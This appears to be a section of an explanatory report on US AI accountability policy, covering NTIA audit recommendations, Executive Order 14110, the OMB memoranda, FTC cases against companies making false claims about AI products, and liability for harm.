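| Government purchasing | Hire an independent evaluator along with the system | Require suppliers to adopt sound governance and assurance practices |

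The agency went further than the group on registries, since it also wanted to record where high-risk systems are in use. Raji's design relies on complaints, but people often don't know that software made a decision about them, and such a record would help with that problem. The agency was more cautious on access. Goodman acknowledges that commenters saw the lack of access as one of the chief barriers to accountability, but the agency recommended supporting access, while the group had asked for a mandate.

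The central recommendation on audits is that agencies should require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI "as needed", using powers they already have or new ones. In some cases the evaluation should come before release and continue afterwards. Davidson told reporters that "high risk" would mean different things in different sectors, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024). Agencies that already had the power to demand evaluations could have acted on the advice at once, but others would have had to wait for Congress to grant it.

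The limit to high-risk systems was not simply a concession to industry. It roughly matched the most common view among respondents to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of auditors that Raji worked on and that the NTIA report also cites, which was that audits should be compulsory only for high-stakes systems. The first of the paper's six recommendations, as listed by the Algorithmic Justice League, is broader. It would require the owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards, with no stated exception for low-risk products.

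Companies and their critics also disagreed among themselves in the comments to the NTIA. Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, while OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on testing. Goodman also quotes a framework in which Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and EPIC, all critics of the industry, warn against rules that rely mainly on audits. They argue that such rules tend to strengthen the largest companies and overburden small ones, especially when the audits are first- or second-party. Raji shares their distrust of audits that companies control, but the three groups also doubted that rules should rely so heavily on audits of any kind.

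Other commenters warned that auditors could become captive to the companies that hire them. In response, Goodman favoured federal support for independent auditors, through data, computing power, research funding and prizes. She also wanted the government to learn to conduct evaluations itself, to check private auditors' work. Extra resources would not stop an auditor from wanting to please a client. A government re-check might, but the report does not recommend the random assignment or central payment that accompanied re-checks in Gujarat.

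Goodman cites the working group's comment on access, government purchasing, model cards and the need for a shared list of risks. The report also describes the group as advocating government credentials for auditors, although the comment only asked governments to explore certification. These citations show that the agency used the group's arguments, but it might have reached the same conclusions without them, because many of the same notes list other commenters who made similar points.

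### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, while the NTIA was still working on its report. An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has granted.

The order required developers of certain "dual-use foundation models" to give the federal government reports that included their safety test results. These were very capable general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. The requirement fell well short of an independent audit mandate, because the order gave outside auditors no right to examine a model and the public no right to see the results.

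The duty also applied to very few systems. Goodman describes the models it covered as more capable than any yet released. Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, the kinds of product that appear most in Raji's work on audits, would have been far less capable than that.

The order affected more ordinary software indirectly. It directed the Commerce Department to develop guidelines and help set technical standards for AI. It also directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which manages the executive branch's internal operations, to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.

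President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended its reporting duty for developers. The order had also told the Office of Management and Budget to write guidance on federal use of AI. Congress had already required that guidance in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and again in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, and a president cannot revoke a statute.

### What survived in the budget office's memoranda

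OMB issued its first AI memorandum on March 28, 2024, and replaced it on April 3, 2025, under Trump. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) trace the first memo directly to the Blueprint and find that the second kept much of the first's structure and substance. Friedler is well informed but not detached, since she co-wrote the Blueprint, contributed to the Biden memo and signed the 2023 comment with Raji. However, the argument rests partly on comparing the wording of the documents, which readers can check.

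Unlike the Blueprint, both memos bind federal agencies. An agency must follow minimum risk management practices for its most consequential AI systems or stop using those systems until it does. The rules cover systems an agency buys as well as those it builds, and companion memos on purchasing apply them to contracts. A company that wants to sell such a system to the government therefore has a reason to meet the rules.

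The memos also cover far simpler software than the order's reporting duty did. Under them, no system is too simple to count as AI. Friedler and Selbst give the example of a Department of Veterans Affairs tool that sorts patients by risk using logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The memos' broad scope fits Raji's concern with everyday scoring systems better than rules for the most advanced models do.

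The Trump memo merged the Biden memo's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems into a single "high-impact" category, but covers mostly the same systems. Both memos list uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as law enforcement risk assessments and access to benefits. The Trump memo's list leaves out election infrastructure and many education systems, including software that detects cheating or influences admissions. The Trump memo also gives less priority to bias and equity, although Friedler and Selbst find that some of the original concern with civil rights remains.

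Each agency's chief AI officer oversees compliance and manages any waivers. In Raji's terms, this is internal oversight. The officer must report to OMB on the agency's use of AI and publish an inventory, so journalists and researchers can at least learn which systems to ask about. Neither memo requires a private lender that uses software to refuse credit to publish anything.

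## False claims about AI products, the FTC and liability

Private companies that sell AI in the United States often have no duty to publish how well their products work, but federal law forbids them to deceive customers about the products' performance. This rule matters to Raji because she thinks many AI products don't work, although debates about ethics assume they do. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), she and her co-authors I. Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst argue that policymakers should ask whether a product works before they ask whether it is fair.

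The fallacy is to assume that an AI product works, and critics of AI often share that assumption with the sellers. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud. If it had accused every racial group at the same rate, it could have passed a bias audit and kept making false accusations.

Raji and her co-authors say functionality is a necessary first step but doesn't replace other concerns. A face recognition system that works perfectly can still help a government track its critics. Functionality also overlaps with those concerns, since a system that recognises white men but not Black women doesn't work for some of the people it is used on.

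### How AI products fail

The paper sorts failures into four groups. The first consists of tasks that no software could do. In 2020, Harrisburg University announced software that would predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were likely to be a criminal, though a face carries no such information. Other tasks are impossible in practice because the right data doesn't exist. Arrest records, for instance, show whom the police arrested, not who committed crimes.

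Engineering failures happen when the task is possible but the developer builds the product badly. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. Because of errors, the software didn't properly account for cerebral palsy, and some patients lost hours they needed.

Some products fail only after release, when conditions change or people use them in unexpected ways. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that predicted sepsis. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the model was producing too many false alerts.

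Communication failures arise when a seller overstates what a product can do. IBM promoted Watson for Oncology as a source of expert cancer treatment advice. Internal documents that leaked in 2018 described some of its recommendations as unsafe and incorrect.

AI systems have become far more capable since 2022, so it would now be a mistake to presume that an AI product doesn't work. But better models don't fix every type of failure. More computing power won't let a system tell from someone's face whether they have a criminal record, and a strong model can still perform badly in a product that uses it for the wrong job. Overstated claims may also be harder to spot now, because buyers who have seen AI do remarkable things have less reason to doubt a seller's next promise. The paper's argument that someone should test each product on the task its seller advertises still holds.

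Raji and her co-authors point to existing law as a way to hold sellers of AI products accountable. Consumer protection agencies can act against deceptive sellers. A buyer can sue for breach of warranty if a product doesn't do what the seller promised, or for fraud if the seller knowingly lied. Product liability law lets injured people seek damages for a defective product, whether or not they bought it. But it mostly covers physical injury and property damage, and US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. Someone who loses a job offer because an AI system gave them a faulty score would struggle to sue under it.

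### The FTC and false marketing

Rai reported that at the Pittsburgh panel in April 2023, Raji said the FTC had begun asking whether it is "false marketing" to sell AI that doesn't work as claimed.

She was probably thinking of the FTC's guidance in *Keep your AI claims in check*, a blog post from February 27. In it, Michael Atleson, a lawyer in the agency's advertising division, warned that some AI products "might not even work as advertised in the first place", whatever other harm they caused. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* makes a very similar argument.

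A claim or omission is deceptive under the FTC Act if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it matters to a customer's decision. The FTC does not have to show that any particular customer was fooled, as the media advocacy group Free Press (2026) explained in a comment to the agency.

Atleson applied this law to AI in his post. A performance claim needs scientific support, and a claim that AI does a job better than an ordinary product needs proof of the comparison. A claim can also be deceptive if it holds only for certain users or under certain conditions. A seller that advertised a face recognition system's overall accuracy could therefore be breaking the law if the system did much worse for minority groups. The law against false advertising would then also address a fairness problem.

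The post said companies could not simply blame the developer who supplied their technology, or claim it was a "black box" they didn't know how to test. It also said FTC technologists could "look under the hood" during an investigation. The post described checks by the agency's own staff and did not include Raji's 2021 idea of sharing the agency's access with outside auditors.

### One case from claim to order

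Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. The company advertised an accuracy of over 98% across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the FTC's analysis of the case (2025). Workado also said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

The FTC alleged that the detector's model had learned to classify only academic writing effectively. Independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. A customer who checked 100 blog posts would have expected about two mistakes but gotten about 47. If people had written half the posts and AI the other half, random guessing would have produced about 50.

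The claim was material because accuracy is the main reason to buy a detector. It was likely to mislead because an ordinary customer could not know what data the model was trained on. The FTC announced a proposed settlement in April 2025, took public comments for 30 days, and later made the order final. The FTC said Workado must stop advertising the accuracy of its detection products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as claimed.

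Under the order, Workado could keep selling the same detector if it described it honestly. An honest description may be enough for buyers, who can go elsewhere once they know how accurate the detector is, but it does less for a writer whom a customer wrongly accuses of using ChatGPT.

It is also unclear how much testing a company needs. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing, though it will probably involve information about how a company trained and tested its model. Common standards for audits, which Raji wants for other reasons, would help settle this. Workado's claim was unusually easy to test, because anyone could paste text of known origin into the detector and check its answer. Few outsiders can do that with software that a bank or employer runs privately.

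### Enforcement under two administrations

The FTC was bringing such cases before Workado. In September 2023, Samuel Levine, who then ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, gave a speech titled *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (Levine, 2023). He described the FTC's first case over a baseless claim about an algorithm, against the investment-advice company WealthPress. He also explained why he did not expect the AI industry to police itself. Self-regulation works fairly well in advertising, he said, because companies challenge their rivals' false claims and the FTC can step in. He said AI companies were instead copying one another in collecting more personal data.

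On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which called its product the "world's first robot lawyer", according to GZERO Media's *FTC cracks down on deceptive claims with AI*. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The law firm Reed Smith noted that three of the other cases concerned business opportunity schemes. These were old types of fraud that used AI as a selling point, so the agency examined whether an AI system worked in only some of the five cases.

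Later cases came closer to Raji's concerns. The FTC accused Evolv, which sold weapon scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well its scanners detected weapons. It accused IntelliVision, a face recognition company, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias (FTC, 2025). In January 2025, agency staff wrote in the FTC's *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025) that they were concerned with harm already occurring, and that speculation about human extinction was well beyond the agency's immediate concerns.

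Enforcement continued after President Trump took office. Andrew Ferguson, the new FTC chairman, had said the agency should enforce existing laws when conduct involves AI "no differently than when it does not", Inside Privacy reported. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software to replace sales representatives. The company said the software could do the job without being trained, managed or motivated. The FTC alleged that the software often could not place calls, schedule appointments or take down an email address, and that customers had to script an answer to every possible question, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Entrepreneurs had paid Air AI millions of dollars.

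The new leadership did reverse one of the Operation AI Comply cases. Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, among many other things. In 2024 the FTC treated this as an unfair practice and obtained an order against the company. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson dissented, arguing that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people cannot avoid. In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the agency to review its past orders, according to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. On December 22 the agency set the Rytr order aside. It said that the original complaint had not met the law's requirements and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

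The reversal left the rule against false performance claims intact. Rytr's tool did what the company said it did, and the complaint concerned what customers might do with it. Christopher Mufarrige, Levine's successor at the consumer protection bureau, objected to condemning a technology just because someone could misuse it, the FTC reported. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the reversal suggests that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness power again. This matters because unfairness law can protect people even when no one has made a claim to them.

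On July 1, 2026, the FTC tried to extend deception law with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which said that a company might be deceiving consumers if it steers an AI system's output against their reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. A company might avoid deceiving them by being truthful about its model's aims. Most of the agency's earlier AI work had concerned claims about what products could do (Inside Privacy, 2026). Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urged the agency to withdraw the statement and return to protecting consumers. If adopted as written, the statement could put a company at legal risk for changing a model to satisfy a state's rules, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that states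 will regulate AI where Congress has not.

Meanwhile, the FTC continued to pursue ordinary deception cases. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 over false claims about "Active Listening", a marketing service they sold as AI-powered. Atleson (2025), in *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases*, notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission was also pursuing companies that exaggerate their use of AI, and that states might do more.

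### Who pays when a product causes harm

An audit mandate requires a company to submit to a test, and a disclosure rule requires it to publish information. Liability makes the company pay for harm but lets it decide how to prevent that harm, which may suit a fast-changing technology better than a detailed rule.

Liability only works if victims can find out what happened and prove it. Suppose a fault in a lender's software will cost borrowers $10 million, and fixing it would cost $2 million. A lender that expected to pay for all the harm would fix the fault. If only a tenth of the losses led to compensation, the lender would expect to pay $1 million and might not fix it. An audit could give borrowers the evidence they need if they could see the findings. Disclosure could help them earlier, but only if they could go to another lender.

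The remedies in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* mostly place the cost on the company that sold the faulty product. Raji and her co-authors thus treat AI much as the law treats other goods, where the buyer does not have to bear the loss when a seller's promise is false. The business that uses a product may also be responsible. Zweifel-Keegan reported in October 2026 that the FTC holds companies responsible under consumer protection law for what their autonomous AI agents do.

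Consumers often can't rely on the FTC for compensation. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away a power the agency had used to recover money for consumers. Levine said the loss had made the agency's work much harder.

### People who never bought the product

Deception law depends on what a seller claims, so a seller who promises little can sell a poor product without breaking the law. The FTC also usually acts after customers have paid. Its orders may deter other sellers, but it lacks the power to examine every AI product before release.

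The larger gap concerns people subject to a product that someone else bought. Deception cases can help them indirectly. Students benefit if a school learns that its weapon scanner doesn't work, even though the seller made its claims to the school. But this works only if the buyer cares about the same faults as the people affected. A police department might be satisfied with a tool that produces many leads, even if some point to innocent people.

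Unfairness law can also protect people who neither bought a product nor relied on claims about it. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after the chain's system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters. The shoppers had suffered an injury they could not easily avoid. The case would probably meet even the stricter test that Ferguson set out in his Rytr dissent, because the harm had already happened. The FTC could not use unfairness law in the same way against a police force, because it regulates businesses.

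Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifting suspect. He had to sue the city, which agreed in 2024 to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based solely on a face recognition match.
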